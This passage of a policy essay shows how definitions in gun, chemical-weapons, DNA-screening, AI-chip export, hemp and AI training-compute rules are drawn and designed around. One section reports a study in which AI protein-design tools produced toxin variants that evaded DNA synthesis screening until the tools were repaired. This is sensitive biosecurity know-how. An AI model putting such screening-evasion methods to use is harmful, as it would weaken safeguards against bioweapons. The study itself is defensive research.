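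The 1934 Act defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". In *Garland v. Cargill* (June 2024), six Supreme Court justices held that a rifle with a bump stock does neither. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that the trigger must release and reset before every shot, as it does without the device, so each shot takes a separate function of the trigger. He added that even if the whole burst counted as one function, the firing would not be automatic, because the shooter must keep pushing the front of the rifle forward with their non-trigger hand.

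Sonia Sotomayor and two other justices looked instead at what the shooter does. In her dissent, quoted by The Trace (2024), a news site that covers guns, she says the shooter pulls the trigger once and then only has to keep up forward pressure. The difference between the two readings matters little to the people being shot at. But Thomas had a good answer on consistency. A skilled shooter can produce the same bumping motion without any device, and ATF accepted that this did not make an ordinary rifle a machine gun. If one pull followed by steady pressure were a single function of the trigger, ordinary semi-automatic rifles would be machine guns too.

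The definition sounds functional but describes how one component works, so a designer could reproduce the result without changing that component. Four justices in the *Cargill* majority, including Gorsuch, were also in the *VanDerStok* majority, and the two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look. The unfinished pistol could be finished into the kind of weapon the 1968 Act described, and the Act also covered weapons that were nearly finished. Further work on a bump stock would not turn a rifle into a machine gun as defined in 1934.

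The 1934 Act does cover real conversions. Any part designed solely for turning a weapon into a machine gun legally counts as one, so a small device that makes a pistol fire automatically is a machine gun even when it isn't attached to a pistol. People who sell these devices are breaking the law outright, as the criminal groups selling fentanyl did.

Thomas observed that Congress could have tied the definition to a weapon's rate of fire, according to Townhall. By the government's estimates, a limit of 300 rounds a minute, for example, would have covered a rifle with a bump stock and left out an ordinary one. But a semi-automatic rifle fires as fast as the shooter can pull the trigger, so Congress would have had to decide whose speed to use in the test. Someone would presumably also have designed a stock that kept the rifle just under the limit.

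ATF removed its bump-stock sentences from the regulations in May 2026. AmmoLand's *ATF Revised Machine Gun Definition Does Not Go Far Enough* (2026) objects that the remaining text still covers combinations of parts, wording that a future administration might use against parts kits. That wording comes from the 1934 Act, so ATF could not have removed it by editing a regulation. AmmoLand has a better point about mechanical bump stocks, which the new text doesn't mention. If a spring replaces the push of the shooter's hand, one of Thomas's two reasons looks weaker, although the trigger still has to reset before each shot.

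### The federal rule in 2026

The text of the 2022 rule is still in force, although gun-rights groups expected it to be withdrawn after President Trump ordered a review of gun regulations in February 2025. In April 2026 a Justice Department lawyer told the parties in the Texas case that the government had decided to keep the definition, according to The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule*.

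On 17 August O'Connor, the judge who had set the rule aside three years earlier, ruled against it again on different grounds. The Supreme Court had decided only that the Act permits such a rule, so he could still consider whether the Constitution does. He found the definitions too vague, because eight factors without a cut-off leave people guessing about when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm and leave ATF too much discretion in deciding. His order protects Defense Distributed, a Texas company known for publishing gun designs, and all members of the Second Amendment Foundation, including people who join later.

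The objection is strong for products in the middle of the table. It is much weaker for something like the Polymer80 kit, which the Supreme Court classified with little trouble, and the order covers one of Defense Distributed's complete build kits as well as its unfinished frames. ATF could answer O'Connor by setting a number, such as eight hours' work by a novice with household tools. Sellers would then know where the limit was, but they could also design products that took a novice slightly longer.

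Four days later, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit vacated a lower court's decision that had struck down part of the rule for not going far enough. California and the Giffords Law Center, which supports gun control, had brought the challenge, but neither had standing to sue, according to Clough (2026), in *9th Circ. Tosses Calif. Ghost Gun Suit Over Standing*. The appeals court didn't decide whether the rule was too narrow.

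O'Connor also found that the rule violates the Second Amendment. The government had cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder, but he answered that those laws concerned accidents and that private gun-making was common in early America. In September, Judge Maryellen Noreika reached a similar result about a Delaware law that banned untraceable guns and unfinished frames. She reasoned in part that because federal law counts a frame as a firearm, unfinished frames "are not functionally different from firearms" and have the same constitutional protection. The Western Journal's *Trump-Appointed Judge Slaps Down Delaware's 'Ghost Gun' Ban as Unconstitutional* quotes the passage. If other courts follow her, showing that an unfinished part is equivalent to a gun will make the part harder to ban.

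Delaware has asked the judge to reconsider her ruling, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling That Tossed 'Ghost Gun' Ban*. The state argues that requiring a serial number on a home-made gun is at most an incidental burden. That seems easier to defend than a ban on possession, because a serial number doesn't affect how well a gun shoots.

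### Printers and files

The federal rule applies to sellers, and someone who prints a frame at home has no seller to run a check. ATF says people may make guns for their own use, with a 3D printer or otherwise, so long as the guns are detectable, and that they generally don't need to add serial numbers unless they are in business. The recovery totals count all home-made guns together, so they can't show how many builders have moved from kits to printers. But the incentive to switch is clear enough. In the earlier example, a buyer gave up when finishing the gun took six hours and cost him 120. A printer that needed only one hour of his attention would reduce that cost to 20 and leave him 80 better off, and ATF's rule wouldn't affect him.

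A few states have therefore tried to regulate what home builders use. New Jersey's law regulates computer files for 3D-printed guns. On 12 February 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal of a challenge that Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation had brought against the law, according to AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026). In August, the challengers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). Files are harder to control than parts because anyone can copy them for free and send them across state lines.

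New York has a law intended to make 3D printers block the printing of guns, and California's Assembly has passed a bill requiring gun-blocking software. In *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means for New York's 3D Printer Gun Blocking Law*, Schwaar (2026) stresses that O'Connor's ruling is narrow, but thinks that it raises new constitutional questions for such states. There is also a practical difficulty, because the software has to identify gun parts by shape alone. This involves the same tradeoff as using a similarity score to identify drug analogues. If the software blocks only close matches to known designs, a builder can alter the file, and if it blocks anything roughly similar, it will stop people printing brackets and toys.

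Better tools can also change an existing item's legal status. A block of plastic that took a machinist a week to turn into a gun part in 1968 might take a careful amateur an evening now. If "readily" depends on time, tools and skill, an item can come within the definition without being altered. Developers of AI models face a similar problem when users can strengthen the models after release. For guns, ATF's exclusion of raw material prevents the most absurd results, since a plain block isn't identifiable as part of anything. But the exclusion also leaves a person with a block and a good enough machine outside the federal rule.

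## Definitions by purpose and function: chemical weapons and DNA orders

Chlorine poses a different problem from the block of plastic because it needs no finishing. Water companies disinfect drinking water with it, and armies have killed people with it since the First World War. A treaty that banned chlorine would shut down a large part of the chemical industry, and one that left it out would seem to permit attacks with it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and binds nearly every state, avoids this choice by basing its rules on what someone intends to do with a chemical.

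### Banned unless there is a lawful use

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW implements, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, regardless of its origin or how it is made. All such chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion.

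The Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for four kinds of purpose. They may be used for peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine, and for protection against toxic chemicals, for example in testing gas masks. Armed forces may use them for reasons unrelated to their toxicity, as they do with some rocket fuels. Police may use them for law enforcement, including riot control, but the Convention forbids armies to use riot-control agents as a method of warfare.

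Britain's 2016 drug act also starts from a broad effect and then makes exceptions, but it exempts substances, such as caffeine, while the Convention exempts uses. The same chemical can therefore be lawful in one place and a weapon in another:

| Chemical and use | On the Convention's lists? | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine for treating water | No | Yes |
| Chlorine dropped on a town | No | No |
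| A few grams of sarin for testing gas masks | Yes | Yes, under strict controls |
| Sarin for filling shells | Yes | No |
| Tear gas for dispersing a riot | No | Yes |
| Tear gas fired at enemy soldiers | No | No |

Whether chlorine counts as a chemical weapon became a public question after the attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that chlorine is a chemical weapon whenever someone releases it deliberately to harm people. It adds that the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted to cover toxic chemicals that nobody had developed yet, which a list could not do.

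The condition about types and quantities lets inspectors check a stated purpose by measuring. Suppose a laboratory says that it makes nerve agent to test detectors and uses 20 grams a year. A stock of 25 grams would fit that explanation, but 50 kilograms would last 2,500 years, so inspectors could reject the explanation without knowing what the director intended.

### What the lists are for

The Convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, but OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The schedules identify the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must check. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses outside weapons, such as sarin and sulphur mustard. Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry may make in large commercial quantities. Some entries give a general formula for a whole family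 of chemicals, as OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019) explains. The class definitions for fentanyl work in much the same way.

Inspectors can also visit some plants that make unlisted chemicals, according to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the Convention. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapons production facility includes plants making an unlisted chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. It would therefore cover a state's large factory for a newly invented agent, even if the schedules didn't list the agent. But the definition leaves out plants that can make less than a tonne, and a poisoner needs far less than that.

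### Novichok

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents called Novichok late in the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who worked in the programme and later exposed it, said that it was partly meant to produce agents whose ingredients would pass for ordinary industrial chemicals and escape international controls. If he is right, the Soviet Union was preparing substitutes for weapons that diplomats were still negotiating to ban.

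In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the agent and gave it to her. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

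The Novichok agent was not on any of the Convention's schedules, but the attack was still unlawful because the agent was a toxic chemical and trying to kill someone is not a permitted purpose. An American drug prosecutor with an unlisted compound would have had to prove that it was substantially similar to a listed one, but the Convention did not require any such comparison between the Novichok agent and a listed chemical such as sarin.

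In November 2019, the Convention's members added two families of Novichok agents and one further compound to Schedule 1, along with a group of unrelated nerve agents. These were the first changes that anyone had made to the schedules, and they took effect in June 2020. They had several practical consequences:

- Industry and farming stopped being acceptable reasons to hold the agents, because members may keep Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
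- The agents now count towards the one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals that each country may hold in total.
- A site that makes more than 100 grams of them a year must declare it, and inspectors can check the declaration.
- Members may transfer them only to other members, and must notify the OPCW beforehand.

The listing also gave customs and licensing officials specific chemicals to look for. This mattered because a few years before the Salisbury attack, the OPCW's scientific advisers had reported that they had too little information to say whether Novichok agents existed.

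The new entries still left gaps. In August 2020 someone poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, and the OPCW's laboratories found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed compounds but was not on the schedule. The purpose test covered it anyway. A state that moves to an unlisted agent faces the same prohibition, so it gains only a better chance that inspectors won't find the agent.

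### What the purpose test costs

Quantity is a good guide to the purpose of an army's stockpile, but not of the small amount an assassin needs. A few grams of an unlisted agent in a laboratory fridge might be for research or for murder. Investigators have to look at orders, emails, equipment and the people involved, and they may learn the purpose only after somebody has used the chemical. A ban that depends on purpose therefore loses part of the advantage of a ban on possession, which lets authorities act before anyone is harmed.

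Inspectors also can't visit everyone who holds a toxic chemical, since that would include farmers and swimming-pool owners. They use the schedules to decide which factories to visit and what to test for. The Convention therefore uses a standard to decide what is illegal and a set of rules to decide where to look. This seems sensible, because leaving a chemical off the schedules weakens inspection but doesn't make anything lawful.

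The test can also reach much further than intended once a country copies it into its criminal law. Carol Anne Bond, an American microbiologist, spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Convention, because she had used toxic chemicals for a purpose that was not peaceful. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover her crime. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that on the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. The government's reading followed the statute's words quite closely, so the Court had to narrow them by appealing to what Congress could plausibly have meant.

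### Checking DNA orders against a list

Companies that make DNA to order also have to judge their customers' purposes, but they begin with a list. A researcher sends a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. Nearly all customers are doing ordinary biology. But in 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic pieces, which prompted private firms to start working on safeguards, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). By the mid-2000s firms had developed screening software for voluntary use.

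According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers screening DNA orders under the American government's 2024 framework compared each stretch of 200 nucleotides with known sequences to find the best match. If the match came from a germ or toxin on a federal control list, the software flagged the order, unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence. The exception is necessary because harmless and dangerous microbes share many genes. Suppliers could also compare the protein each stretch would produce, since different stretches of DNA can code for the same protein.

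When an order is flagged, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it, as Gammack describes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Gammack's company sells synthetic DNA and wants the law to make its competitors screen orders too. The list picks out a few orders whose purpose someone will check, which is roughly how the Convention's schedules work.

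Sequence matching is a similarity test that a computer can score. Two designer drugs with nearly the same structure can act differently. DNA screening has the reverse problem that proteins with quite different sequences can act alike, because a protein's action depends largely on its shape and different sequences can fold into similar shapes.

### The redesigned proteins

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether someone could use AI to exploit this gap. They used freely available AI design software to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, with altered sequences. They then ran the variants through four of the screening tools that DNA suppliers use. The tools did not detect the variants reliably and missed thousands of them.

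The team worked with the tools' developers to fix the problem before publishing. The repaired tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work like the originals. This is a large improvement, but the figure doesn't apply to all possible redesigns, because it depends on those predictions and on the design software the team chose. The whole study took place on computers and did not show that any of the variants would be dangerous, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out. Some of the sequences that still escaped may be useless.

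The repair also concerns variants of proteins that scientists already know to be harmful. According to a comment published by the Science Media Centre when the study came out, it is harder to predict which entirely new proteins would be dangerous. Those proteins have no original to be compared with.

Suppliers could catch more redesigns by flagging anything with even a faint resemblance to a hazard, but somebody has to investigate each flag. To take invented figures, suppose a company fills 100,000 orders a year, and the looser setting raises false alarms from 0.5% of orders to 3%. Its staff then have 2,500 more orders to investigate, which at three hours each takes 7,500 hours, or about four people's working year. Honest customers also wait longer for their DNA. This extra work and delay is one reason that suppliers who screen carefully worry about competitors who don't.

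### Screening for what a sequence does

American guidance from 2010 tied the screening of DNA orders to listed germs and toxins. According to ASPR, part of the health department, the revised version covers any sequence that contributes to a germ's ability to cause disease or to a substance's toxicity. The EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, has also urged the government to go beyond lists of organisms and define worrying sequences by hazard.

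"Function-based screening" can mean two different things. In the first, experts compile a list of sequences that experiments have linked to harm, whichever organism they come from. This improves on a list of dangerous germs because it leaves out their harmless genes and adds the harmful genes of germs that no government regulates. In the second, software predicts what an unfamiliar protein would do. This could in principle catch a new toxin, but the prediction may be wrong, and a supplier can't check it by experiment before shipping the order. The DEA raised the same difficulty about a receptor test for fentanyls.

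The 2024 framework was due to move to a definition based on function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance suppliers needed to apply the new definition. The government replaced the framework in November.

Vagueness is less troubling in DNA order screening than in the Analogue Act. A customer whose order looks suspicious usually faces questions and a delay, not a 20-year sentence, so the public doesn't need to know exactly which orders will be flagged. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, list "strategic ambiguity" among the goals of their non-profit, Sentinel Bio. They want enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which supplier would let an order through. Suppliers do need to know what the law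 requires of them, but the government can tell them without publishing every detail.

### The rules in 2026

The new American policy, which the White House released on 5 November 2026, takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what those suppliers must do. They must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, down from 200, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use.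 Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and the algorithm for recognising them, and will test the screening tools by trying to get past them. This is a good answer to the problem Wittmann and colleagues found, because NIST can update the test without waiting for Congress. But NIST's duties depend on available funding, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the policy makes DNA suppliers and their customers responsible, and not necessarily the developers of AI design tools.

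The policy's main gap is that it covers only federally funded buyers, so privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, 王 (2026) adds objections from American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries about DNA pieces too short for the rule to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rule applies only to new benchtop machines, and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Monrad and colleagues concede that checking gene-length orders alone is no longer enough, and are working on ways to screen shorter pieces.

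Two bills in Congress would extend the duty to private customers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced one of them in January. It would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Britain's government published voluntary guidance for suppliers and buyers in October 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway to keep their access to the American market. Suppliers with no American customers have no such incentive. Neither do suppliers whose American customers are all privately funded, as long as the policy covers only federal grants.

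## Products built just under a numerical limit: AI chips and hemp

Kevin Esvelt's worry about pieces of DNA too short to be screened applies to any numerical limit, because anyone who knows the limit can stay just under it. Lawmakers still like numerical limits because courts can apply them without the disputes among experts that a similarity test produces.

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The United States used numerical performance limits, which apply whatever the buyer says, partly because it could not rely on a test of how the chips would be used. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which introduced the licences, explains that China removes barriers between its civilian and military industries, so sellers find it hard to tell which goods are for weapons.

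### The 2022 limits and the H800

The first rule covered a chip only if it reached limits on both calculating speed and interconnect, the links that pass data between chips. Officials measured calculating speed by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip could do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it worked on, and set the limit at 4,800. A chip reaches that with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes a second. Officials used the highest speeds the maker claimed in its manual or brochure, so they didn't have to test anything. They also counted any speed a chip was "programmable to have", so a maker couldn't comply by slowing a chip with software that the customer could change back.

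Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had two products at or above both limits. Its A100 scored about 5,000 for calculation and had links of 600 gigabytes a second, while the newer H100 scored about 15,800 and had links of 900. Because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could avoid it by reducing one figure. About a month later it announced the A800 for China, an A100 with its links cut to 400. The H800 followed in 2023, with the same calculating speed as the H100 but links of 400.

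A rough formula shows how little this cost the buyer. The time a job takes is approximately

operations / calculating speed + data sent / link speed + data read / memory speed.

Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them affects how long training takes. In an invented example, a training job takes 100 hours on H100s, with 80 spent calculating, 15 sending data over the links and 5 reading memory. On H800s, the time spent on the links rises to 34 hours and the total to about 119. Real software does some of this work simultaneously, so this total probably exaggerates the delay. Running a finished model that fits on one chip takes no longer on an H800.

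The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication between servers. That gives some idea of how much computing capacity they gave up to work with limited links, though they might have reserved some units on an H100 too.

### Total performance and density

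By October 2023 the government had concluded that chips outside its limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Nvidia had announced a substitute in about a month, and officials took a year to respond. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set new limits that ignored link speed, so reducing it no longer exempted Nvidia's chips. Any chip with a calculating score of at least 4,800 now needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800.

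The bureau renamed the score "total processing performance" and spelled out how to calculate it. Companies had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", so two engineers could have given the same chip different scores.

A limit on each chip would still have let customers buy several smaller ones. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. A chip that scores 2,000 on 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, and three of them together score 6,000. The combined limits for data-centre chips looked like this:

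| Total processing performance | Density at which the rule applied |
|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | None |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 4,800 or more | Any |

Chips with the highest scores or densities needed a licence. For the others, an exporter could notify the government and, if it did not object within 25 days, ship to China.

Nvidia prepared three new chips for China, and all of them stayed under the limits in the table. The L2 scored about 1,540, below the 1,600 at which density began to matter. The L20 scored about 1,910 with a density of 3.1, and the H20 scored about 2,370 with a density of 2.9. Density falls if the maker spreads the same performance over more silicon. The H20 used a piece of silicon as large as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, and a piece smaller than about 740 would have put its density over the limit of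 3.2. The bureau had designed the density limit to stop people combining small chips, but it also gave Nvidia a reason to make a large chip with lower performance.

The third row of the table was much harder to exploit. A chip scoring 2,400 would have needed an area of more than 1,500 square millimetres to stay below a density of 1.6, and factories can normally print only about 850 in one piece.

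The rule did not cover gaming chips, or any others that their makers had not designed or marketed for data centres, if they scored under 4,800. This brought back a little of the purpose test. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored about 5,300, so the company made the 4090 D for China, which scored about 4,700.

### What the H20 kept

The 2023 limits did not cover links or memory. Nvidia gave the H20 links as fast as the H100's, at 900 gigabytes a second, and faster memory than the H100's. The last two columns of this table apply the earlier formula to two invented jobs that each take 100 hours on an H100. The first is the training job, and the second is writing text with a finished model, which takes 2 hours of calculating and 98 of reading memory.

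| Chip | Performance | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory (GB/s) | Training (hours) | Writing text (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | 100 | 100 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | 119 | 100 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | about 550 | 95 |

A model writes text one small piece at a time, and the chip has to read through the model's stored numbers for each piece, so writing text depends on memory. The H20 had only 15% of the H100's calculating speed, which made it poor for training, but it was about as good as the H100 for this kind of inference (running an already trained model). That comparison slightly overstates the H20's performance, because a model must also process the user's question before answering, and that step takes a lot of calculation. The 2023 rule still worked for training, its main target.

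In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed, the two features Nvidia had preserved. The US government relented in July, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

### From weaker chips to fewer chips

President Trump went further in December 2025 and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the H100's calculating speed and even faster memory. It would take about 98 hours to do the invented training job and 70 to do the invented text-writing job. The rule that followed in January 2026 let officials consider licences case by case for chips that score under 21,000 and have memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualified easily, so Nvidia didn't have to weaken it.

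Another condition capped sales to China at half the number of chips that Nvidia shipped to customers in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Outside laboratories also had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to screen for improper use. The earlier limits applied to each chip and never restricted the total. A customer with a million H20s would have had the raw computing speed of about 150,000 H100s, but would have needed more electricity and many more machines.

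Officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many arrived. China also restricted imports because it wanted its companies to use domestic processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

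A Chinese company can also use chips in foreign data centres over the internet. Because it imports nothing, it can rent the strongest chip on the market, whatever limits apply to chips exported to China. The US government asked for advice on rented computing in 2023, after reports that Chinese companies were operating data centres outside China. On 16 November 2026 it moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

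### Hemp and the weight of a gummy

Congress legalised hemp in 2018 and had to distinguish it from marijuana, which comes from the same plant. It defined hemp as cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight. Delta-9 is the form of THC most associated with marijuana's high.

A concentration limit works reasonably well for a field of plants, but much less well for sweets. A 4-gram gummy can contain 12 milligrams of delta-9 and still be at 0.3%. Many gummies contain between 2.5 and 10 milligrams, so the weight of the sugar and gelatine is enough to make them legal. The H20 stayed under its limit in a similar way, by spreading its computing power over a large area of silicon.

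Other products avoided delta-9. Manufacturers converted CBD, a non-intoxicating compound in hemp, into delta-8 THC, which is intoxicating. Growers could sell flowers low in delta-9 but rich in THCA, an acid that becomes THC when heated. A flower with 0.2% delta-9 and 20% THCA passes the 2018 test, but smoking it can yield about as much THC as smoking a flower with 17% delta-9. American poison centres took 3,276 calls about delta-8, delta-10 and a related compound called THC-O in 2022, nearly twice as many as in 2021, according to La Opinión's *Prohibición federal del THC de cáñamo entra en vigor* (2026).

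In November 2025, Congress changed the definition of hemp to apply the 0.3% limit to all forms of THC, including THCA. The new definition also limits each container of a finished product to a combined 0.4 milligrams of THC and other cannabinoids (compounds of the same family) that have similar effects. Because this limit covers cannabinoids according to their effects, manufacturers can't avoid it by switching to another intoxicating relative of THC. The definition also excludes synthetic cannabinoids and those that manufacturers convert from others.

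The whole change was due on 12 November 2026, but in September Congress postponed most of it to 11 December. Only the exclusion of cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce naturally took effect on the original date (Angell 2026, *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*). Sellers immediately looked for gaps in it. According to Perez Uribe Guinassi, in *Part of a federal ban on hemp products has now begun*, they decided that it did not cover any compound that can occur in the plant, whatever its actual source. On that reading, laboratory-made delta-8 could stay on the shelves, and many shops removed only THC-O and HHC. The Food and Drug Administration was supposed to publish a list of natural cannabinoids but had not done so.

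The larger change had not yet taken effect on 3 December, when Reed (2026) described it in *THC ban takes effect in days*. A 5-milligram gummy would have 12.5 times the new limit, and dividing a packet into more servings wouldn't help because the limit applies to the whole container. High Times' *Washington Is About to Ban Most Hemp THC* reports an industry group's estimate that more than 95% of hemp products would fail. These include some CBD products that contain only traces of THC. Cannabis Business Times' *US Senators Finalize Plan to Rescue Hemp Products From Ban* (2026) reports that Senators Tim Sheehy and Amy Klobuchar have introduced a bill to regulate the products instead of banning them.

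### Where the design effort goes

The 2022 chip rule limited a chip's total performance but not its performance density. The hemp law limited THC concentration but not the total dose. In each case the government later added the missing limit. Manufacturers then adjust whatever the rules still don't measure, provided that customers still want the product. Nvidia first reduced link speed to keep calculating speed, then reduced calculating speed when the government stopped limiting link speed.

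The cycle of new limits and redesigned products doesn't have to go on for ever. The new hemp limit applies to the total dose of THC and its relatives, which is close to what intoxicates people, so it leaves designers little room. Someone who wanted 5 milligrams of THC would have to buy 13 containers. No single measure works as well for AI chips, because different jobs need different mixtures of processing power, memory and connections to other chips. Limiting all three would leave fewer ways around the rule, but it would also cover more chips that raise no concern.

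Companies that stay just under such limits have a good defence against the charge that they "evade" them. A driver who goes 54 miles an hour where the limit is 55 is obeying the law, and the roads are safer for it. A chip that scores lower does calculate more slowly, whereas an unlisted drug may be more dangerous than the one it replaces. Matching one H100's calculating speed takes nearly seven H20s, which together use almost four times as much electricity. If the aim was to make training expensive in China, the H20 was a partial success. The H800 was closer to a failure, because its buyers gave up little performance.

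Selling a weakened chip may also slow the growth of Chinese competitors. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in 2023 that its restrictions might give Chinese suppliers a chance to fill the gap. But every chip sold adds to the computing power available in China now, and the H20 added most in aspects of performance that the rule did not limit.

In 2023 the bureau also asked companies to propose chips limited in a more useful way. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could work together at full speed, but data could move between the group and anything outside it at no more than 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction. Tamper-proof hardware would enforce the limit. Customers could train small and medium models but would struggle to combine thousands of chips to train a very large one. Nvidia had also reduced link speed in the H800, but that chip's links were 400 times faster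 than the limit in the bureau's example.

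## Training-compute thresholds, and models built from other models

Chip rules limit the computing power a buyer can get. Other laws set thresholds for training compute, the computing power used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois use 10²⁶. A developer can stay below a threshold by training a weaker model or by building on an existing model.

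### Why laws count operations

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer feeds it text in small pieces, called tokens, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next one. Each token costs roughly six operations per parameter, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European threshold. Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware. For example, 10,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% of their top speed.

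Language models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more computation, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present. Compute can also be estimated before there is a model to test. A company has to reserve thousands of chips in advance, so it usually knows whether a training run will cross a threshold.

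The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to indicate that a model is "general-purpose". Training compute misclassifies some models in both directions, so the guidelines allow exceptions based on what a model can do. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold, but the guidelines exclude it because it can do only one task. They also include a model below the threshold if it is unusually versatile.

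### What crossing a line triggers

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it with adequate cybersecurity | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model and report safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much as in California, but large developers must also file a disclosure statement | January 2027 |
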